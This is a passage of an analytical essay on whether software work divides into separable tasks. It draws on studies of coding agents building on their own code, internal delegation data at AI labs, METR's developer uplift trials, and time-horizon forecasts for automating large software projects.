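The work a milestone needed also depended on what came before it. Agents working through a whole sequence could remember earlier milestones, and in the first half they needed up to about 17% fewer turns than for the same milestones done separately. This advantage later disappeared because they had to spend more effort on debugging. In the notation of the shop example, *d* was negative early in the project and positive towards the end, at least when measured in an agent's turns rather than a person's hours.

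### A paired test

The agents in SWE-Milestone kept their memories, so the two versions of the test differed in more than the code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by having the agent start every change with no memory of the others. They took 100 chains of three changes from 50 Python projects. The agent made the second and third changes twice, once in code that contained the developers' earlier changes and once in code that contained its own. They tested five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of results.

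Averaging the success rates of the ten combinations gives:

| Change | From the developers' code | From the agent's own code | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (same code in both) | 41.5% | 43.2% | +1.7 |
| Second | 39.1% | 35.1% | −4.0 |
| Third | 52.1% | 44.9% | −7.2 |

The first row shows how much the results vary by chance. The other two show that the same task was harder when the agent had done the earlier work itself. All ten combinations did worse on their own code, by 5.6 points on average over the second and third changes. When the agent also had to keep all the earlier tests passing, its success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

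In the agents' own chains, success rose from 35% at the second change to 45% at the third because the third changes happened to be easier. The penalty for building on their own code had grown, but anyone who saw only these chains would have concluded that the agents were improving. In other benchmarks, later steps may be harder, and a single chain would then exaggerate the penalty.

So measurement independence fails here by a modest 5.6 points, about an eighth of the success rate when agents start from the developers' code. The changes were small, with a median of 17 lines, which leaves an agent little room for bad design decisions. Three steps are also too few to show whether the loss would keep growing, though in SWE-Milestone's longer sequences the gap in scores widened throughout.

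The isolated results also underestimated how many chains agents would complete. Multiplying each combination's three success rates on the developers' code predicts a completion rate of about 10%. Agents working on their own code completed about 15%, even though all the earlier tests still had to pass. This is probably because an agent that can handle one change in a project can often handle the next two as well. In these short chains, that mattered more than the damage agents did to their own code.

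### Broken code and awkward code

An agent can make later work harder by leaving broken code, or code that works but is difficult to build on. Pan and colleagues separated these cases by checking whether the inherited code passed the tests for the earlier changes.

In 68% of the pairs it did not. Agents then solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code, and they almost never repaired the old fault. In one project, Claude Code had to write a function that reads a list of changes from text. The function lost the line endings when it split the text, so it failed its tests. When Claude Code was next asked to make another part of the program accept text, it copied its faulty method and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, it used their correct method and succeeded.

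When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the penalty disappeared. Agents succeeded 56.6% of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents in the experiment never saw the tests, but a team that runs all its earlier tests after every change should catch many of these faults before anyone builds on them.

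Patel, Hou and colleagues reached a different result a few months earlier in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). They deleted the contents of certain functions from open-source programs, had agents write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the same tests as the original code. An agent then had to resolve a real issue involving those functions, starting from either the agent-written version or the original.

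Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 points. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring, which depends more on how the code is arranged. In 454 cases the model succeeded with only one of the two versions, and 64% of the time it was the human-written one. Standard measures of complexity didn't predict these cases. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handled errors or unexpected input, which no earlier test had checked. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the original stopped with an error.

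The two studies may disagree because Patel and colleagues used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have written worse code. Their design also works against the agents, since they dropped cases in which an agent's rewritten function already resolved the later issue, even though that is the best starting point an agent could have left. Because the original programs are well known, a model may have seen a project's real repair in training and may apply it more easily to the human code it was written for. That could favour human code in both studies, but probably more in theirs, which drew on widely used benchmarks.

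Even the newer study has a case where working code caused trouble later. An agent had to make a scheduling program run under Python 3, which lacks some of the names that Python 2 used. The project's developers had handled this by defining the old names once for the whole file. The agent instead corrected only the lines that its task exercised, and it passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project's real history used the old names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

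This looks like the damage Naur described, where a change works but doesn't fit the rest of the program. However, the test is somewhat unfair to the agent. The developers who wrote the later code could use the old names because a colleague had made them available. If the project had grown from the agent's version, they would have noticed that the names were missing and written something else.

### Instructions, newer models and human code

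When Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to write cleaner code, the agents did not become more successful. A prompt that warned against oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which all old and new tests passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A prompt that told the agent to plan first, and to tidy up once the code worked, had a similar effect. Across three models, the two prompts raised costs by about 12%, and in most cases the code started out cleaner but still deteriorated from step to step. These results fit the weak correlation between erosion and failure, and suggest that untidy code was not the main problem. However, the prompts may also have distracted the agents from the task.

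Newer models don't all write tidier code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for its GPT-5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for its Opus 4.7. Other models have since overtaken all of these. *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026) reports that agents now write better code, but that in 73% to 100% of solutions they rebuild functions that existing libraries already provide. Naur's group B made much the same mistake when it ignored what its compiler could already do. In *Dex Horthy* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026), Horthy argues that the models have improved but that agents left unattended still ruin healthy codebases. Horthy's company, HumanLayer, ran its own experiment, which failed, but it also has a commercial interest in the argument.

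Human code decays too. Orlanski and colleagues measured up to 30 points in the history of each of 473 Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects that had enough data, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.34 in the projects' latest versions and 0.68 in the agents' code, where it also grew five times as fast per step. But a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements for a young program, while a step in a project's history is the gap between two sampled changes, often to a mature program. The agents' code was also wordier, but that measure relies partly on 137 rules that the researchers designed to detect patterns typical of AI models, so it may miss wasteful patterns that are more common in human code.

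None of these experiments had people do the later tasks. Patel and colleagues considered having developers build on agent-written code, but that would have required recruiting many of them. In the paired tests, the human code also had an advantage over the agents' code because it came from versions that the projects had accepted, often after a colleague's review. A fairer comparison would have someone review the agent's code before the next task began.

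Without such experiments, it isn't clear how inherited code affects the time people take. If forty changes make a program harder to work on, the forty-first will take a person longer too, so times measured in a clean copy will be too short for both people and AI systems. The time horizon would be distorted less if both slowed down equally. But a developer who remembers making the earlier changes might lose much less time than an agent that has to work out from the code what it did before.

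## What measurements inside organisations show

Benchmarks in which agents build on their own earlier code are closer to real development than previous benchmarks, but researchers still choose the tasks. Inside a company, people give agents whatever needs doing that day, in code that colleagues may be changing at the same time. Records of this work cover tasks within their actual projects. Their main weakness is that staff decide which tasks the agents get.

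### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI studies how its own research staff use coding agents. Some of them build infrastructure, so much of this use is for ordinary software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish a delegated task without human intervention. The first two rows below give the rates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The third row is calculated from the first.

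| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Two tasks of 2 to 4 hours in a row, if failures are independent | 5% | 21% |

A task in the longer band takes a person about twice as long as one in the shorter band. Agents finished 46% of the shorter tasks in October. If each longer task were equivalent to two independent shorter ones, they would have finished about 21% of the longer tasks (0.46 × 0.46), but they finished 35%. METR's results have a similar pattern, and some of the same explanations could apply, such as failures that tend to occur together. But staff may also delegate an all-day job only when it looks routine, in which case the longer tasks were easier than most tasks of that length.

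OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which has the same main title. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would take and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The company updated its method for the November figures, so some of these details may have changed.

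Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. Suppose that 40 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear tasks probably aren't typical either, because it is easier to tell whether a program has stopped crashing than whether a new component suits the rest of the system.

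Given the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers, a task estimated at three hours at OpenAI may not be a three-hour task on METR's scale. This is one difficulty with comparing benchmarks to internal results, as Ramez Naam does for OpenAI and Google.

The measured success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours, so counting only unaided successes would have more than halved the success rate for tasks of that length. A count of interventions also doesn't show whether the researcher corrected a careless mistake or told the agent something about the project that it couldn't have found out for itself. Only the second is a sign that the task depended on knowledge from outside it.

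An agent's unaided success doesn't prove that a task is separable either, because an agent with access to the codebase can look at how the other parts were done. Its success does suggest that the task didn't require knowledge that existed only in someone's head, which is still informative because Naur thought programmers' most important knowledge was of this kind.

There are other signs that agents can provide some of what people used to learn from colleagues. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Part of *c*, the time in the shop example that belongs to no task, may therefore be shrinking. But these are mostly anecdotes about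 getting experiments to run, for which logs and error messages are available. We can't infer from them whether an agent could explain why a colleague designed a system in a particular way.

### How the choice of tasks moves the figures

Success also varies widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving (running trained models and delivering their answers).

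This is roughly what one would expect if agents did better on work that is easier to separate. Someone watching a training run can often report a problem without changing anything that other people rely on, while serving code has to work with the model, the hardware and the programs that send it requests. But the two kinds of work differ in many other ways, including how much new code they require, so the 54-percentage-point gap doesn't measure separability.

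It does show how easily the overall figure could move. Suppose that agents did only these two kinds of work and that their success rates never changed. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate would be

0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%

If staff then learned to delegate more monitoring, until it made up 40% of tasks, the rate would rise to about 47% even if the agents didn't improve. These numbers are only an illustration, because the two rates aren't specific to the 2-to-4-hour band. But OpenAI's staff did change what they delegated. In January, they used agents mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August, they used agents more for everything, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring.

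The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the rise in the agents' success rate from 23% to 46%: stronger models and better choices about what to delegate. Those choices would include how to divide the work. A researcher who has used agents for six months may have learned to settle an interface before handing over a task, or to keep the part that depends on a colleague's unfinished code. In that case, the success rate measures her skill at dividing work as well as the agent's skill at programming.

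The bias can also go the other way, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds down the success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Grouping tasks by estimated length removes some of this effect, but tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

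Some kinds of work hardly appear in the data. OpenAI classified its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute, that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. In interviews that The Rundown AI described, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgment. Decisions about a project as a whole are probably among the hardest parts to separate from the rest, and people seldom delegate them.

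### What maintainers require beyond passing tests

When an agent finishes a task at work, someone still has to decide whether to use the result. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to *merge* it into the main version of the program. Benchmarks usually replace this decision with tests. METR found in 2025 that agents' results look substantially worse when people assess the whole change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites a follow-up study from March 2026, which mainly found that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged.

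Tests usually check what a program does, while a maintainer also cares about how it works and what will happen to the code later. Suppose an agent builds the shop's page of past orders and every test passes. The maintainer might still reject the change because the agent wrote its own function for sorting dates when the program already had one. She might also know that a colleague is about to move the order records to another database, and that the new code would make the move harder.

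These two objections have different implications for dividing the work. The lead developer could write a rule for every task that existing functions must be used where possible. An agent that broke the rule would have done its task badly, but the task could still be separable. The planned move to another database is a fact about another part of the project, so the task description could mention it only if its writer knew about it and realised that it mattered.

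An agent that is likely to meet each of a reviewer's requirements can still often fail to meet them all. If a change has to meet ten requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). On a benchmark that tests only six of them, its success rate would be about 74% (0.95⁶). The same agent does better on the benchmark because four of the project's requirements aren't tested.

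Epoch AI has tried something similar with its own office work, most of which isn't programming. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI systems tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judging them by the standards expected of people. The systems had to find the necessary context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including two newer ones, in which none met the standard for an employee.

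A score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could have used 65% of the work unchanged. Work that fell short of the standard may still have been useful, since an employee might finish a good draft much faster than they could do the task from scratch. To know how much time delegation saves, one would have to measure the time people spend preparing the task, checking the result and repairing it, which a success rate doesn't include.

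### Timing developers with and without AI

METR tried to measure AI's total effect on people's time with a randomised trial. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking larger pieces of work into tasks of an hour or two. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

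The result seemed to conflict with METR's benchmarks. METR had recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, about as long as the tasks in the trial (METR 2025). But the developers in the trial knew their own code, so an hour of their work could correspond to several hours for a newcomer. Their changes also had to suit a real project. And the benchmarks tested AI systems working alone, whereas the trial measured whether developers finished sooner with AI's help. An AI system that succeeds half the time could still slow down a developer who has to check everything it does.

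The models in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

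One reason is that developers held tasks back. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to join the trial, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some who did take part were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

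An invented example shows how much the choice of submitted tasks could matter. A developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If she submits only the first eight, both totals are 16 hours and AI appears to save nothing. The trial would have measured the submitted tasks accurately, but its result would leave out the time AI saves on the other two.

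What counts as "the same task" can also change when developers use AI. Some developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of work when they had agents, or that the finished code differed in quality, documentation or the number of tests. If a developer uses AI to write twice as many tests in the same time, her recorded speed-up is zero, although the extra tests may help whoever works on the code next.

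The trial's design also assumes that the time a task takes doesn't depend on how the developer did earlier tasks. In the shop example, task B took 4 hours after task A but 6 hours without it. If AI did most of task A and the developer learned little from it, task B might take her 6 hours without AI. The extra 2 hours would count as time spent on a task without AI, which would make AI look more useful than it was. The effect could be small in projects the developers already knew well, but random assignment doesn't remove it.

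### Several agents and one developer

Even the time for a single task became hard to record, because some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent did the first. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes giving an agent instructions for task A, then work on task B by hand for 50 minutes. She might then spend 20 minutes checking A, 10 minutes remembering where she was in B, and 30 minutes finishing B.

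| Way of measuring | Task A | Task B | Sum | Length of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From first to last minute of the task | 80 min | 110 min | 190 min | 120 min |
| Minutes spent actively on the task | 30 min | 80 min | 110 min | 120 min |

The first method counts some minutes twice. The second leaves out the 10 minutes she lost switching between tasks. She could assign those minutes to A, since she wouldn't have lost them if she had done only B, or to B, since she spent them trying to remember it. Neither choice is wrong, but they give the tasks different times. The session still took two hours, so the tasks' combined time is measurable even though neither has a clear time of its own.

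Running several agents at once is now common at OpenAI. According to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. The practice is less common elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues found that a little over 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at some point each week. For people who work this way, the number of tasks finished in a month may be a more useful measure than the time each one takes, if the tasks are comparable.

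METR considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, which would make individual task times unnecessary. But even more developers might refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI completely. The comparison would also need more people to detect the same effect, because developers differ so much.

### Giving everyone the same task

Another solution is to give all developers the same task instead of letting them choose. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant worked on the same script for *fine-tuning* (training an existing AI model further). They had eight hours of active human time to make it run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

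Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Participants also had less reason to refuse, since everyone could use a fairly capable model.

The design solves several of the earlier problems. Nobody can withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, and everyone's result is measured on the same scale, the script's running time. Counting only active human time also avoids the question of whose time an agent uses when it works alone, though a project's schedule may still depend on how long people wait for the agent.

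But to gain this control, METR gave up most of what made the developer trials realistic, leaving the pilot close to a benchmark task with a person added. Participants weren't working on their own code, which they would have known for years, and nobody had to maintain the result. A script's running time is easy to measure, so the task resembles those on which agents tend to do best. Because the pilot used only one task, it can't show how the speed-up varies between tasks or whether work on one task affects the next.

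The figure of 1.8 also depends on how quickly progress slows. People who optimise a program often make the largest gains early. If people using the older model improve the script very little after the fourth hour, a slightly better result with the newer model can look like a saving of several hours. On a task with steady progress, the same small advantage would save only minutes.

A whole project would not go 1.8 times as fast either. If tasks like this one made up a quarter of the hours and nothing else changed, the project would take 0.75 + 0.25/1.8 ≈ 0.89 of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.13. The speed-up would be smaller if saving time on these tasks added time to other parts of the project.

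### What delegation reveals about separability

Anthropic's internal measure rests on a similar assumption. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they take people, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

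Weighting tasks by time is sensible because it keeps a hundred tiny jobs from counting for more than one large one. But it gives Claude's share of the listed tasks, which may differ from its share of the project. Suppose the listed tasks take people 1,000 hours, Claude leads 260 hours' worth, and joining everything together takes another 300 hours that nobody lists. Claude then leads 26% of the listed work but only 20% of the whole project. Supervising Claude also takes time, so people would save less than 260 hours.

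The larger difficulty is that people choose what to delegate. In a hypothetical project with 100 tickets, the team gives 30 to agents, which complete 46% of them, or about 14, without help. The team does the other 70 itself. Perhaps those depended too much on the rest of the project for an agent to complete, or perhaps the developers enjoyed doing them or didn't trust the agents enough to try. So agents could have completed anywhere from 14 to 84 of the 100 tickets. Data from a thousand similar projects wouldn't narrow that range if every team chose its tickets the same way.

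Field data can still show that many tasks are separable enough to delegate. At OpenAI, agents complete nearly half of the 2-to-4-hour tasks delegated to them, by the company's own standard, in code they share with other people. This is hard to reconcile with the view that hardly any work on a large system can be done without its original developers. It is compatible with Newman's view, because a project can contain hundreds of tasks that an agent can do and still depend on a few decisions that nobody could have delegated.

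An organisation could learn more by selecting some tickets at random before anyone decides who should do them, then having agents attempt them all, including those that developers would normally keep. The team would record the hours that people spend writing instructions, answering questions, reviewing and repairing, and would check a few months later how much trouble the code had caused. Tickets where a mistake could do too much damage would have to be exempt, and these might well be among the hardest to separate from other work. For the rest, the team could measure how agents do on work that developers would normally keep.

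## What the answer changes in forecasts based on task length

Many forecasters extend METR's trend from tasks that take hours to projects that take years. The date they get depends on how long a time horizon they think a large project requires, and therefore on whether the project can be divided into independently measured tasks.

### Newman's calculation with current figures

In Second Thoughts, Newman argued in 2025 that AI won't have fully automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years, like Scalyr. The best systems then had a time horizon of about two hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours, which Newman put at about 16 doublings away (more exactly, 16.6). At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 7 months, AI would reach that length around the beginning of 2035. Newman allowed a few more years for AI to go from a 50%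 success rate to full competence.

Both inputs have changed since then. Faisal reports that in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures are consistent with METR's earlier result that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, since growing from that to 40 hours in 15 months takes one doubling every 3.6 months.

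From 40 hours, 200,000 hours is 12.3 doublings away. Counting from November 2026, the trend reaches projects of different sizes at these dates:

| Size of project | Doublings from 40 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One person-year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 10 person-years | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
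| 100 person-years | 12.3 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

Newman's date therefore becomes about four and a half years earlier. About one year of that change comes from the longer time horizon and the rest from the faster doubling. Newman had also tried a doubling time of 4 months, which gives a date around early 2031, so that version of the calculation has held up well.

Known errors in the measurements don't move the forecast date much. ErnestScribbler found that time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. A 10% error in the doubling time also moves the date by about four months. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds 7 to 9 months if the 80% horizon is still a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizon.

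Extrapolating the trend too far is a much greater risk. Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Counting 12.3 doublings also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard, which Nguyen and Fithian found wasn't true even for shorter tasks. Nearly all of those doublings are beyond the length of any task METR has timed.

### Projects that divide into checkable parts

An AI needs a time horizon of 200,000 hours to complete a 200,000-hour project only if the project behaves like a single task. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that many do. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A day's work on a simple browser game has recognisable components, but they keep affecting each other. Writing a design document and assigning tickets starts to help when the work takes a month, and people nearly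 always break up projects that take several years. Cotra thinks very few tasks are intrinsically a year long, though a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture may be one.

If this is right, AI systems that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be enough. Some would manage and divide up the work, others would do the parts, and good records would replace a shared understanding of the whole. If "consistently" means succeeding 80% of the time, the 50% horizon would have to be about 400 hours. The trend reaches that in late 2027, more than two and a half years before it reaches 100 person-years.

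A 100-person-year project contains 2,500 tasks of 80 hours, and at an 80% success rate about 500 of them fail on the first attempt. An early date forecast from task length therefore holds only if tests catch those failures, retries fix them and the parts fit together.

Cotra acknowledges that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people with no wider knowledge of it might take two months. If planning always took a third of the project's length and one system had to do all the planning, a 100-person-year project would still require a time horizon of 33 person-years. That brings the date forward by only about six months, to early 2030. How much decomposition helps depends on whether planning grows with the project and whether AI systems can divide the planning too.

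Cotra's colleague Tom proposed instead measuring a project by the calendar time that a large team would need. Scalyr took 100 person-years of labour but only ten calendar years. Ten years is 9.0 doublings from a working week, and at the current pace the trend reaches that length in mid-2029. This assumes that an AI system's horizon in team time is also about a week and doubles as fast, which is uncertain. On METR's tasks of up to about 20 hours, solo time and team time have been very similar, so nobody has yet had to choose between them.

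Cotra inferred that time horizons measured in solo time should start growing faster than exponentially in early 2026, but there is little sign of this so far. In January her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The November figure, about a work week, is close to the top of her original range. Between February and November the horizon doubled about every 5.2 months. That is slower than the overall trend, but it is weak evidence because the February estimate was so imprecise.

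Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, applies the argument from checkable parts to a narrower class of work, namely checkable tasks that need few new ideas. Earlier in 2026, he forecast that by the end of the year AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Yet he put the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Most of that research isn't easy to check, because experiments take a lot of computing or someone has to use judgment to interpret them. He therefore treats success on huge checkable projects as only a limited guide to success on work that is harder to check.

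### Whether each doubling gets easier

Greenblatt also gives the main argument for faster-than-exponential growth. An agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can continue on a task of any length. Once it has learned to plan, divide work and recover from errors, it uses the same skills in the tenth month as in the first. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks should therefore take less progress in AI than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. He thinks checkable tasks have already entered this phase, because mistakes in them are easier to spot.

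The AI Futures Project built the same idea into its forecasting model. An AI system that could do anything a person can, for as long as necessary, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth has to speed up. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, considers this a good argument but warns in a note for METR that there is very little data on how sharply growth will speed up. In the AI Futures model, changing only how sharply it does so moves the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050.

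It's easy to see why. Let the next doubling take 3.6 months and each later one take *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

3.6 × (1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) months

and if *r* is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon in November 2027 | Trend reaches 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | about 580 hours | early 2029 |
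| The same time | about 400 hours | mid-2030 |
| 10% more time than the one before | about 320 hours | mid-2033 |

After a year, the highest and lowest horizons would differ by a factor of 1.8. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 times the lower end. So METR could measure time horizons for another year and still be unable to tell these cases apart, even though their forecast dates for a 100-person-year project are four and a half years apart.

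Past data don't settle it. METR found that for models released from 2019 to early 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But most of those models had time horizons of minutes or less, and the argument about planning and recovery mainly concerns longer tasks. The doubling time has also shortened since then, perhaps for a temporary reason. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to developers' rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that a program or person scores. The essay forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November, as the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

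Growth could also speed up because AI might make AI research faster, regardless of how projects divide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

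Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling overall progress would require. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, effective labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because improvements get harder to find over time, Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

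Cotra means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, for much the reason Brooks gave, and she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. Cotra acknowledges that the estimate rests on a long chain of assumptions. Simply halving the 3.6-month doubling time would also be a mistake, because the models behind that figure probably already benefited from some of this acceleration.

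The AI Futures Project now relies heavily on the same evidence. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Showing that large software projects can't be divided into independently measured tasks would therefore weaken this forecast less than the original one.

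### Skills that short tasks may not test

Newman argues that the same planning skills don't work for projects of every length. He writes that he could never have built Scalyr in 2005, when he built Writely. He first had to fumble through large projects at Google, and then learn more at Scalyr. Some habits that suited Writely, such as fixing each problem as it came up and postponing the rest, would have damaged the larger project. An AI system trained on projects of up to a year might also have learned habits that would damage longer ones.

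On this view, 2035 was the date when the time horizon trend would reach 200,000 hours, more than a date for automating projects like Scalyr. Newman describes his estimate as balanced on "the slender reed of a single graph". The time horizon has since grown faster than he assumed. If it had doubled every 7 months, as in his trend, it would have reached a working week only in early 2028. The faster growth counts against his dates but has little bearing on his argument, because METR's longer tasks could still leave out the skills he has in mind.

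Projects outside the suite are better evidence. The C compiler and Greenblatt's trials show that agents can do months of work without a human lead developer making every decision. But Greenblatt makes an exception for software that is hard to build by small improvements, such as distributed systems, in which many computers work together, and programs that depend on difficult algorithms. Scalyr was a distributed system, so the two men may agree about it more than their forecasts suggest, and disagree mainly about how much other software resembles it.

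Kwa objects to long extrapolations for a more basic reason than Newman does, which is that the population of tasks from which METR draws its suite isn't sharply defined. This does little harm for short tasks, but for tasks of months or years, different reasonable choices could produce quite different trends. METR's self-contained tasks don't settle, for example, how much help from a manager a "three-year task" allows. With the same AI system, a designer who allows a weekly meeting might get a much longer time horizon than one who allows none.

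Kwa also warns against treating each doubling as a halving of the remaining human work. Suppose an engineer has to intervene ten times in a project, for 10 minutes each time. With a better AI system, she intervenes only five times, but the system's mistakes are subtler and take her 20 minutes each to sort out, so she still spends 100 minutes in total.

### How far benchmark horizons exceed those on real work

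Naam thinks these forecasts have the wrong starting point as well as the wrong slope. He compares two estimates of the length of task at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time. He makes the first indirectly, by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. The second uses data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. According to Faisal, the company data give a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

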